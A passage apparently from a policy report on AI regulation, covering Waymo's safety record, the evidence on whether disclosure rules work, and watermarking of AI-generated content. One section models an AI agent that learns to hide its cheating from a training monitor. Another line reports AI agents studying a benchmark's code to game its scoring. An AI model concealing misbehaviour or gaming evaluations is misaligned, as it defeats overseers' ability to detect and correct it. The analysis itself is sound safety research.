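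Some of the advantage has little to do with driving skill. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the insurers' study, 31 were empty when they crashed, so fewer people were there to get hurt. The study also found no fatal Waymo crashes, but this means little because 50 million miles at the human rate would have produced only about one.

Both comparisons also cover only surface streets, so neither measures how safely Waymo's driverless cars drive on freeways. The cars did not use freeways in the years that the insurers studied, and Waymo leaves freeways out of its human benchmark.

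### School buses and construction zones

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station, WXIA-TV, broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month, citing "a media report" as its reason (Michigan Public, 2025).

The news led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check video from its bus cameras, which showed that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses about 20 times since the school year began in August. Bus drivers had not reported any of these cases, the district's assistant police chief told Fox 7 Austin (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The cars had hit nobody, so the crash-reporting order did not require Waymo to report these cases to NHTSA, and neither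 comparison of injury crashes would include them.

Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, but refused the district's request to suspend service near schools. On 10 December, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents.

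The violations continued, and by mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24, including one on 12 January (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The NTSB opened its own investigation that month. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. The agency said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the software repair complete (Reuters, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo said it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

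Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, so 24 violations do not disprove Waymo's claim that its cars do better. To check that claim, an outsider would need to know how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered a stopped bus. But the figures do show that a recall may not fix the fault, so someone has to keep checking afterwards. The Austin school district could do this because its buses already had cameras.

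Waymo's freeway problems followed a similar course. On 18 May 2026 its cars drove into active construction zones, which led to restrictions and, in June, a recall of nearly 4,000 vehicles. On 5 November three more Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another appeared to try to drive around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

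California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of the workers and equipment in work zones. It will lift the restriction once Waymo demonstrates an effective correction, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, although the order applied only in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

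This was a narrower use of the permit system than the suspension of Cruise, because Waymo could keep serving city streets. A complete ban could easily have done more harm than good, since at the insurers' rates, moving a million miles of city travel from Waymo's cars to average human drivers would cause about 1.2 more injury crashes. No comparable figures exist for freeways, so the DMV had to weigh an unknown overall crash rate there against a specific danger that had come back after Waymo's attempts to fix it.

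### Rules, company or competition

Cruise worked under the same federal order and the same California permit system as Waymo, so the rules alone can't have been enough to produce Waymo's record. It is hard to say whether Cruise's cars crashed more often, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage. The insurers' researchers judged 50 Cruise crashes serious enough that someone might have reported them to the police, but they had no suitable mileage figures for calculating a rate. They could do that only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

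The gap also limits what anyone can conclude about driverless cars in general, because a company with a bad record has little reason to volunteer the figure that would reveal it. Teoh and colleagues recommend compulsory mileage reports by month and place, which should be little burden on operators, who already track their cars. They also want NHTSA to stop companies from redacting entire crash descriptions. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), David Harkey, the institute's president, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

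Comparing states doesn't separate the causes either. Arizona and Texas imposed far fewer conditions than California during the years of the insurers' study, yet Waymo's injury rate was well below the human rate in both Phoenix and San Francisco. California's permits may not have made the cars any safer. It is equally possible that Waymo made its cars cautious enough to satisfy California and used the same software in Phoenix, in which case Arizona also benefited from California's rules.

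An earlier study by Teoh and Kidd (2017) found that the Google project that became Waymo had a crash rate 64% below that of human drivers. The study came out years before the federal order, so the order can't explain all of Waymo's safety record. But those cars carried trained test drivers who could take over, and California already required crash reports by then.

Commercial pressure probably mattered too. A company racing a rival has a reason to expand before its cars are ready, but it also has a reason to avoid a notorious crash. Uber's self-driving programme did not last long after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. The rules strengthen the motive to avoid crashes, because losing a permit after a crash hurts a business more than bad publicity alone.

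Most likely, Waymo's engineering produced most of its low crash rate, and regulation did more to expose and limit particular failures. The evidence for regulation's role is stronger. Independent researchers used crash data collected under the federal order, and the DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads and kept Waymo's off the state's freeways. Nobody has measured how many injuries those decisions prevented.

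### Sixty years of vehicle standards

Rules for ordinary cars have a much longer record. Congress passed a vehicle safety act in 1966, and the first federal standards soon required manufacturers to fit seat belts, steering columns that collapse in a crash, and other protective equipment. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can test them and order recalls.

NHTSA's best-known estimate of the benefit comes from its statistician Charles Kahane, who calculated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half. He started with the number of people who died each year and estimated how many more would have died without these technologies.

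This is an estimate of what the technologies achieved, only part of which was due to the standards. Kahane's total includes equipment that manufacturers fitted before any law required it. He estimates that belts saved 115 lives in 1960, before federal standards, even though few people wore them. Some buyers would have kept paying for safer cars without a mandate, and laws requiring people to wear belts account for some of the lives saved in later years.

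The economist Sam Peltzman raised a more radical objection in 1975, in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. Engineering studies at the time implied that highway deaths would have been about 20% higher without the required safety equipment. Peltzman argued that those studies ignored how drivers respond. If a crash is less likely to kill the driver, some people will drive faster. They may then have more crashes and kill more pedestrians, whom the equipment doesn't protect.

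To test this, he used data from before the standards to predict what death rates would have been without them, allowing for influences such as income, alcohol and the number of young drivers. Actual death rates once the standards were in place were about as high as he had predicted. He concluded that the offset was virtually complete and that regulation had not reduced highway deaths. His figures over time suggested that fewer people had died inside cars and more pedestrians had been killed, as the theory implied. His comparison between states did not show this pattern.

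Such a response could make an estimate like Kahane's too high, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 people a year die in crashes and a new belt halves the risk of death in each crash. The drivers' response leads to 20% more crashes, so 60 people die. An analyst who looks only at those crashes would calculate that 120 people would have died in them without belts, and would credit the belts with saving 60 lives. But the extra crashes would not have happened without belts, so the belts saved only 40.

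Later research found that Peltzman had identified a possible effect but greatly overstated its size. In 1984, John Graham and Steven Garber showed that his result depended heavily on the form of his equations, and that reasonable alternatives implied that the standards had saved lives. Robert Crandall and Graham found that same year that drivers may have taken some extra risks, but that the protection from the standards outweighed them.

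The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav had better data for their 2003 study of seat-belt laws. American states passed these laws at different times, which gave them a comparison group, and they measured how many people wore belts. They found that belt use reduced total traffic deaths, with no significant evidence that it made driving more careless, but belts saved significantly fewer lives than NHTSA had assumed. A 2007 study of NASCAR races by Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit did find more reckless driving in response to safer cars, but race drivers can win money by taking risks, so they have more to gain from recklessness than commuters do.

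Driverless cars could produce a different kind of offset. A passenger who feels safe won't make a robotaxi drive faster, but cheap and convenient rides may lead people to travel more, and the cars also drive many miles empty between passengers. Teoh and colleagues warn that this extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit of a lower crash rate. By their figures, human drivers have 5.3 times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars. If that ratio held, driverless cars would be in more injury crashes than the human drivers they replaced only if they drove more than 5.3 times as many miles.

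## Whether disclosing test results changes what companies do

Publishing an AI model's test results reduces harm only if someone who reads them acts differently as a result, and this leads to a repaired model, a delayed release or less use of a dangerous model. Governments, rival developers and the public could each act on the results, but they need different things from the disclosure.

### Who has to act on a result

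To act on a disclosed test result, a government has to understand it well enough to judge the danger and have the legal power to demand a repair or stop the product. A rival developer has to be able to reproduce the fault in its own model and fix it. The public has to be able to compare products and choose a safer one, or complain loudly enough that the company or a legislator responds.

Suppose a company writes that outside experts spent 200 hours attacking its new model, found several ways round its safeguards on biological weapons, and reported them to staff, who have since fixed them. Companies often summarise red-teaming this way. A regulator could use the summary as a reason to ask for the full report, but couldn't tell from it how serious the faults were or whether anyone had checked the fixes. A rival would learn that such faults exist, but not how to look for them.

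If a company reports 50 hours of testing and no faults, customers might wrongly conclude that its model is safer than another company's, when its testers may have stopped too soon.

Rival companies and customers benefit from different details in published test results. A rival needs the method of attack, which customers can't use. UK AISI found that in nearly every run, clearer instructions kept GPT-6 Astra from attacking outside targets. This finding was unusually useful to customers because they can write such instructions without understanding how the model works.

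Nobody has measured how often disclosed test results lead any of these audiences to prevent harm from AI. Researchers have studied older disclosure rules by comparing places that had them with places that did not.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later Los Angeles County voted to require restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. County inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the result.

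Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), compared inspection scores, tax records and hospital admissions before and after restaurants began displaying hygiene grade cards. They found that the cards raised hygiene scores by about 5%. Revenue had not varied with hygiene before the cards, but afterwards an A grade brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

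The hospital figures were important because inspectors might have become more lenient once a low grade could cost a restaurant money, which would have raised grades even if kitchens were no cleaner. If fewer people were falling ill, the kitchens had probably improved.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that this health finding did not hold up over a longer period of data. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state in the mid-1990s, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch, and was fading when restaurant grading began. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, much of which never had the outbreak. Neighbouring Orange County, which had the outbreak but did not grade its restaurants, is a closer comparison.

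| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County | 23.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County | 25.5 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

In 1998 the rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in Orange County. A simple difference-in-differences between the two would imply that the grades caused 4.4 extra cases per 100,000 people, which is hardly plausible. One outbreak can easily outweigh the effect of a rule. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern Californian counties and found the same apparent effect, although none of those counties had changed its grading.

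Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles did fall relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. This is possible, but the outbreak is a better explanation, because improved hygiene from the grades doesn't explain why the decline began before the grades did, or why it was steeper in Orange County in 1998.

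The grades may still have affected health. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues noted that better research designs lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most admissions. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But without the hospital data, it is harder to rule out lenient inspectors as an explanation for the scores. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules, reports that Ho's other research found grade inflation in San Diego.

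Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide had introduced restaurant grades since the 2003 study. In 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified, someone cited the fall in illness as a reason to introduce grades.

### Drinking water

Since 1998, American water utilities have had to give their customers an annual report that lists any violations of drinking-water standards. Bennear and Olmstead studied 517 utilities in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003 in *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008). Larger utilities, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their total violations by 30% to 44% and their more severe health violations by 40% to 57%.

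*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023), a nationwide follow-up, compared utilities that had to publish a report with similar ones that only had to provide it on request. Disclosure cut health-related violations by about a third, and the improvement lasted for at least the four years studied. Whether a utility printed the report in a newspaper, posted it or put it online made little clear difference.

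This is the strongest of the older results, and it is surprising because customers can't switch to another water supplier. Even if they all drank bottled water, a utility would lose only about 3% of its household sales. Political pressure is also an unlikely explanation, since the improvement did not depend on customers' incomes, race or party. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that utility staff learned from measuring and reporting violations, then changed how they worked. The researchers had no data on those changes, so they reached this explanation mainly by ruling out the others.

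The researchers measured recorded violations, not illness. A utility can reduce recorded violations by sampling water when or where it is likely to pass, and earlier research in Massachusetts had found utilities doing this. Checking for this nationally would have required collecting paper records from more than 46,000 utilities. The researchers were able to test whether utilities were adding more disinfectant, which kills microbes but creates by-products that may cause cancer, and they found no sign of it.

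Utilities also had to meet binding limits on contaminants before the reports began. The study therefore shows the effect of adding disclosure to an enforceable standard, and most frontier AI laws have no such standard.

### Stolen data and heart surgeons

Many American states require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti used federal data from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that these laws cut identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average (*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, 2011). Breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts, so the laws would have prevented about 2% of the total. Identity theft cost Americans $56 billion in 2005, and 2% of that is more than $1 billion.

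Breach notices could work by letting people watch their accounts, or by embarrassing companies into protecting data better. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), a later study of how companies respond, calls the notification laws' effectiveness "far from settled". Some laws' effects may also differ greatly from the average. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes research that separates the laws by whether companies must also inform regulators and credit agencies, and by who can enforce them.

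Surgeons' report cards are the clearest warning about disclosing test results. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass operations in December 1990 and individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Officials adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient can see risks that aren't in the data.

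Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 2% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk. On average, 3.6 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon turns away the 20 sicker patients, the expected death rate drops from 3.6% to 2%, although the surgeon is no more skilful. Adjusting the rate imperfectly for how sick the patients are removes only part of this apparent improvement.

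Early studies reported dramatic improvements but looked only at patients who had the operation, so surgeons' choices about whom to operate on could affect the results. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided this problem by following elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. It compared the trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

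After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% less ill before treatment, judging by their earlier hospital stays and costs. Operations increased, but only among healthier patients. Among sicker heart-attack patients, the share readmitted with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%. The information had a benefit, in that sicker patients became more likely to reach teaching hospitals, but on balance costs rose and patients fared worse. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done harm, at least in the short run. They cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons admitted accepting only healthier candidates because of the cards.

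*Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2013) found that surgeons responded four times as strongly to new information about their own performance from Pennsylvania's surgeon report cards as they did to the cards' effect on profits. Many surgeons apparently wanted to be good at their job. A disclosure rule can appeal to this motive and still tempt some people to choose easier cases.

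### Whether AI meets the conditions

Disclosure worked best where companies could not choose what was measured. Los Angeles inspectors visited restaurants at random times, whereas surgeons could pick their patients and some utilities picked their samples. AI developers are more like the surgeons because they design most of their own tests and set many of the thresholds, so a developer that wants a clean report can test for a danger its model handles well.

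Diners can also compare restaurants because all are graded on the same scale, but two AI companies may test for the same danger with different tasks, time limits and safeguards. Evaluators can disagree even about the same model. OpenAI and UK AISI reached opposite conclusions about whether Astra stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor.

Where people see a test result affects whether they act on it. In San Francisco, researchers worked with the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores beside restaurant listings. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that this reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A pop-up alert for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that got an alert became less likely to get a second. AI developers usually publish test results in long documents on their own websites,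 and few people read these before using a chatbot. Corporate buyers or journalists might read them and pass on the important parts.

When disclosure is voluntary, it is hard to tell why a company has not disclosed its results. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues studied Maricopa County, Arizona, where restaurants can choose whether to have their grade posted online. Only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade, and the best A-graded restaurants were less likely to post than weaker A-graded ones, perhaps because they felt no need to prove their quality. The new AI laws make some disclosure compulsory, but companies still decide much of what they disclose.

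Readers of test results also need a better supplier to switch to. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, so a customer who switched to avoid that weakness would probably find it in the new system too. The water utilities are a more encouraging example because they improved without any competition. But a company such as OpenAI already runs many tests and discusses them internally, so it may learn little from writing them up for a regulator. A smaller developer that has never tested for a danger could learn much more.

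Finally, the company has to know how to fix the fault. A restaurant can clean its kitchen, and OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. But nobody has an equally dependable way to fix a model that recognises when it is being tested or does more than it was told to do.

Judged by these conditions, disclosing AI test results seems less likely to change what companies do than restaurant grades or water reports. It could still help government testers and engineers at rival companies, who understand the results and can act without waiting for customers to leave.

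### Reports filed under Executive Order 14110

The Biden order is the only measure under which the US federal government has required companies to report AI test results. The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey of companies in 2024, and that September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order before the department finalized the rule.

The order gave officials no new power to stop a model with worrying results. They might have used the reports, which were not public, to warn other agencies or plan their own tests without outsiders hearing about it. The lack of a public intervention is therefore poor evidence that they ignored the reports, but the secrecy also means the order can't be cited as a success. A future reporting law would be easier to judge if it required the agency to publish how many reports it received and what it did about them.

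The export controls that the government imposed in response to Mythos in 2026 showed that information about a model's abilities can lead officials to act. But Anthropic had disclosed the danger voluntarily, and the controls were based on a trade law unrelated to AI disclosure.

### Three gaps between a duty and its purpose

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Stanford researchers, describes three fallacies in laws that make companies disclose their training data. One of the researchers, Rishi Bommasani, was a lead writer of California's report on frontier AI, so the criticism comes from people who generally favour transparency.

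One fallacy, called the specification gap, arises when a law requires information that can't serve the law's stated purpose. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of the data used to train their models, including whether that data contains personal information. But someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on their own information needs to be able to search the data, and no current law provides for that.

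The enforcement gap arises when nobody makes sure that companies disclose, or that what they disclose is true. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency. California can sue under its unfair competition law, but the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, and a frank disclosure might expose the developer to a much larger copyright claim, so a company could rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. Nutrition labels, which many people propose as a model for AI, have a similar weakness. When the FDA sampled foods at random in 1994, 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling.

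Even an accurate disclosure may not change behaviour, a problem known as the impact gap. Readers may not understand the information or may have no better product to choose, and companies may respond unhelpfully. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because declaring sesame is less risky for a company than failing to keep it out. People with a sesame allergy then had fewer foods to choose from.

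Disclosing test results can fail in the same ways as these data and food disclosures. A red-team summary may omit how severe a fault is, it may go unchecked, and a company could warn that every model is dangerous so that no one can accuse it of hiding a risk. Shen and colleagues recommend a standard format, one agency with clear responsibility, and disclosures detailed enough for journalists, researchers and litigants to interpret for everyone else. They also say that disclosure is the wrong tool for some goals.

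### Repairs that only hide the fault

Even a company that responds to a bad test result may not remove the danger. Developers often correct a model by retraining it with a penalty each time a monitor catches it misbehaving. The model may stop misbehaving, or it may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) sets out when each outcome is likely.

In Hochberg's mathematical model, an AI agent faces a series of tasks, some of them impossible. It can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat and conceal it, or report that the task can't be done. Success earns a reward of 1, and so does cheating unless the monitor catches it. Cheating takes a little effort (*k*), and concealing it takes a little more (*c*). The monitor catches open cheating with probability *d*ₒ and concealed cheating with a lower probability, *d*ₖ. Hochberg assumes that training gradually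 makes the action with the highest net reward more common.

Once the penalty takes away the reward for detected cheating, open cheating pays 1 − *d*ₒ − *k* and concealed cheating pays 1 − *d*ₖ − *c* − *k*. Concealment pays better whenever

*d*ₒ − *d*ₖ > *c*

that is, whenever the drop in the chance of being caught is worth more than the effort of hiding. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, that *k* and *c* are both 0.05, and that honest work costs 0.2. (These numbers are invented.)

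| What the agent does | Payoff before the penalty | Payoff with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats openly | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cheats and conceals it | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Works honestly on a task it knows it can do | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gives up on an impossible task | 0 | 0 |

Before the penalty, the agent cheats openly on every task. Afterwards, it works honestly on the tasks it knows it can do. On impossible tasks it still cheats every time but now hides it, so the monitor flags 30% of those tasks instead of 90%. A company that published only the monitor's figures would appear to have cut cheating on impossible tasks by two-thirds. Giving up on these tasks would be the agent's better choice only if the monitor caught more than 90% of hidden cheating.

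Hochberg finds two remedies that do not necessarily encourage a model to hide its cheating. A developer can fix the flaw that rewards cheating, or reward the model for honestly reporting that a task is impossible and check a sample of those reports. He also proposes comparing the monitor used in training with a separate one kept out of training. If the separate monitor is better at spotting concealed cheating and flags much more of it, the fix has probably failed. The comparison does not work if the model has learned to fool both monitors.

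The result follows from the assumptions, but nobody has measured these costs and detection rates when training a real language model. Hochberg also re-analysed 266 published training runs in which researchers had penalised coding models for signs of deception. Of the 119 runs with low deception scores, 75 still did much better on the tests the model could see than on the full set. A low score was therefore poor evidence of good behaviour, which supports his warning about trusting a monitor's score. But large gaps of this kind were less common with stronger penalties, appearing in 21 of 29 runs with no penalty and 13 of 90 with the strongest. The data therefore do not show that penalties increased concealment.

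Because of this risk, OpenAI leaves the training rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a sample. When reading a safety report, it therefore helps to know how the company made a fault disappear. Hochberg wants developers to report whether a repair penalised the failure or removed its cause, and whether an independent monitor confirmed the result.

### Attackers, complacency and weaker testing

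The most obvious objection to publishing test results is that attackers can read them too. A description that lets a rival company reproduce a jailbreak would also let a criminal do so. AI agents may also read what is published. During the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents studied the benchmark's paper and code to work out how it would score them.

A workable practice in computer security is to report a flaw privately to the affected companies and publish it once they have a fix. An AI developer could likewise share an attack method with the government and rivals first, and tell the public only how often the attack worked and whether the fix held. Knowing how often an attack worked gives attackers little help. This approach is less useful for open-weight models, because users can keep running an old copy after the developer publishes a fix.

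Disclosure can also become a substitute for action, because a legislature that has passed a transparency law can tell voters it has dealt with the problem. The agency that runs the scheme may also have less time for the worst offenders. New York City set aside $3.2 million to introduce restaurant grades, which increased its food safety budget by about 19%. Supporters can reply that the realistic alternative is often no law, as the defeat of tougher AI bills suggests, and that disclosure produced large gains in drinking water. However, the water reports supplemented legal limits. Legislators would find it harder to use an AI disclosure law as an excuse for inaction if it also stated which test results require a company to delay a release.

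A more serious objection is that companies will look less hard for problems they would have to disclose. If a law requires developers to publish whatever they find but doesn't say how hard they must look, the company with the most thorough testers will have the worst report. A New York employer that doesn't want to post its bias audit could skip the audit altogether. Hochberg's penalties apply to AI systems rather than companies, but the incentive is similar because the penalty depends on detection in both cases.

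Without a duty to disclose, companies have reason to hide bad test results. Bommasani and colleagues use the example of tobacco companies, which drowned out independent research linking smoking to lung cancer and later faced long and expensive litigation over it. If a disclosure duty discourages testing, a better remedy than dropping it is to require a minimum amount of testing and have an outsider do some of it, as Los Angeles did with its inspectors. The law could also treat a company that finds and repairs a fault more leniently than one that never looked. To see whether a disclosure rule is discouraging tests, a regulator could require companies to report the hours and computing power they use for testing alongside the number of faults they find. If testing and faults both fall after the rule takes effect, the drop in faults is not evidence that the models are safer.

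## How AI-generated content is marked and how often the label appears

Labelling rules depend on several companies doing their part in turn, and the process can fail at any stage. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to make a realistic video of a flood, and the tool's developer embeds a mark in the file. The user trims the video in an editing program and posts it on a social network. The network compresses the video, checks it for marks and, if it finds one, shows viewers a label. But trimming or compression may destroy the mark, the network may not check for that kind of mark, or it may put the label where few people see it.

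European law makes developers responsible for the first step, marking AI-generated content. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) point out in *Drowning in AI Slop* that individuals who post deepfakes for personal, non-professional reasons may be exempt from the AI Act's disclosure duty. Much of the labelling is therefore left to social networks. A separate European law, the Digital Services Act, requires networks with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce risks to elections, public security and fundamental rights. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but does not require them.

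### Metadata, watermarks and fingerprints

The signature on a file's C2PA metadata depends on the file's exact bytes, so software can detect any later change. A smaller copy of a picture has different bytes and no longer matches the signature, even if it looks identical, and a screenshot doesn't keep the metadata.

An image watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that a detector can read. Because the watermark is part of the picture, it can survive some resizing and compression that would invalidate the metadata. It can also carry a key for looking up the lost metadata record. A fingerprint serves a similar purpose without changing the picture. Software computes a short code from the image and searches a registry for a close match, so a company that registers everything its tool generates could recognise copies later.

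Searching a registry can produce false matches. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) estimates that a service holding millions of files needs a false-match rate of one in ten million comparisons or lower. Even at one in ten million, a search through ten million images would produce one false match on average.

The three researchers, who work for Original Pictures Technologies, tested openly available watermarking and fingerprinting methods. At that false-match rate, the best fingerprint recognised 75.5% of altered images. Detectors for TrustMark, a family of watermarks, also gave false alarms, reporting a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of images that had none. The researchers would avoid this by checking for a specific expected key. When they used watermarks and fingerprints together on the same set of altered images, at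 least one method worked for 69% of them. But adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint so much that 62% of images no longer matched their own registry entry.

### Marking text

In plain text, the mark has to be in the choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. In a method that Kirchenbauer and co-authors published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into favoured words and the rest. The model slightly raises the chance of each favoured word. A reader notices nothing, but a detector with the same key can count the favoured words and check whether there are too many to be a coincidence:

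z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here G is the number of favoured words, T is the total number of words and γ is the share of favoured words expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured words, and the bottom is the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

Suppose a text has 200 words and half of all words are favoured by chance. An unmarked text would contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the detector counts 130, z is 30/7.07, or 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high. If someone rewrites parts of the text and only 115 favoured words remain, z falls to 2.1. About one unmarked text in 50 would score at least that high, so a teacher who relied on such scores would regularly accuse innocent students.

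Longer texts make the test stronger. If 65% of the words are favoured, z is 3.0 for 100 words, 4.2 for 200 and 6.0 for 400. Halving the surplus over 50% quadruples the amount of text the detector needs. To reach a z of 4, it needs about 180 words if 65% are favoured, but about 710 if only 57.5% are.

Editing weakens a watermark by more than the share of words changed. If the key uses the previous four words to choose the favoured ones, changing one word also removes the signal from the next four. Delbianco and colleagues calculate the effect of an editor who doesn't know the key and replaces words at random. If the editor replaces 10% of the words, only 0.9^5, or 59%, of the positions still carry the signal. In the example, the expected count of favoured words would fall from 130 to about 118, and z from 4.2 to 2.5. The detector would need almost three times as much text to bring z back to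 4.2.

Google has used a related method, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini products since 2024. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that every Claude model released after 2 August would use a watermark based on it. SynthID-Text draws several candidates for the next word according to the model's ordinary probabilities, then picks one through a knockout tournament in which scores derived from the key decide each round. In the setting the companies report using, the watermark does not change the probability of any single response. The key has no effect when only one next word makes sense, as often happens in computer code.

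Some users objected that the watermark would ruin Claude's code, and the business press reported cancelled subscriptions. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. SynthID-Text had no measurable effect on prose quality. On programming problems, one model's success rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7% and the other's did not fall.

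Detection was the bigger weakness. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector found the watermark in 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. On code, it did little better than guessing. A company could follow the EU's Code of Practice, with its 200-token minimum, and still produce many short texts whose watermarks go undetected. But the researchers used a simple detector, and the companies' own may well be better.

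### What a positive result is worth

When few of the texts a detector checks are AI-made, most of the texts it flags can be human-written, even if the detector is good. For example, if 100 of 10,000 texts are AI-made, a detector that catches 90% of AI-made texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 90 AI-made texts and 99 human-written ones.

| Share of texts that AI made | AI texts flagged, per 10,000 checked | Human texts flagged, per 10,000 checked | Chance that a flagged text is AI-made |
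|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. When a tenth of the texts are AI-made, a flag is right 91% of the time, but when a hundredth are, it is wrong slightly more than half the time. Users therefore can't tell how far to trust a flag if a company publishes only its detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make flags right 90% of the time in the second row if the hit rate stayed the same, but a stricter threshold usually misses more marked texts.

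A correctly detected watermark does not prove that AI wrote most of the text. Anthropic acknowledges that if a person writes an essay and asks Claude to polish it, the result may carry the watermark although the ideas and most of the sentences are the person's own. Text with no detected watermark may still come from a model that uses a different key or no watermark. Delbianco and colleagues propose that detectors report one of three results, "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive", with separate limits on wrongly finding a mark and wrongly ruling one out. Google's released detector also has an uncertain category.

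### What the impossibility results prove

In 2024, Zhang and co-authors proved that an attacker can remove any watermark that doesn't reduce the quality of the content, if the attacker can produce altered versions that keep the quality and can judge whether each is as good as the original. The proof rules out a guarantee against every attacker, but it doesn't show that removal is easy or that most people will try it. Critics sometimes cite such proofs as evidence that watermarking can't work, but Delbianco and colleagues stress that this one doesn't make every watermark in use worthless. A watermark can still identify the large amount of AI content that nobody has tried to disguise, though that content is probably less dangerous than a determined fraudster's.

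Sadasivan and co-authors proved a limit on detection, even when nobody attacks the mark. Their measure of a detector is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen machine text than to a randomly chosen human one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. If d is the statistical distance between the two kinds of text, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, then

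score ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

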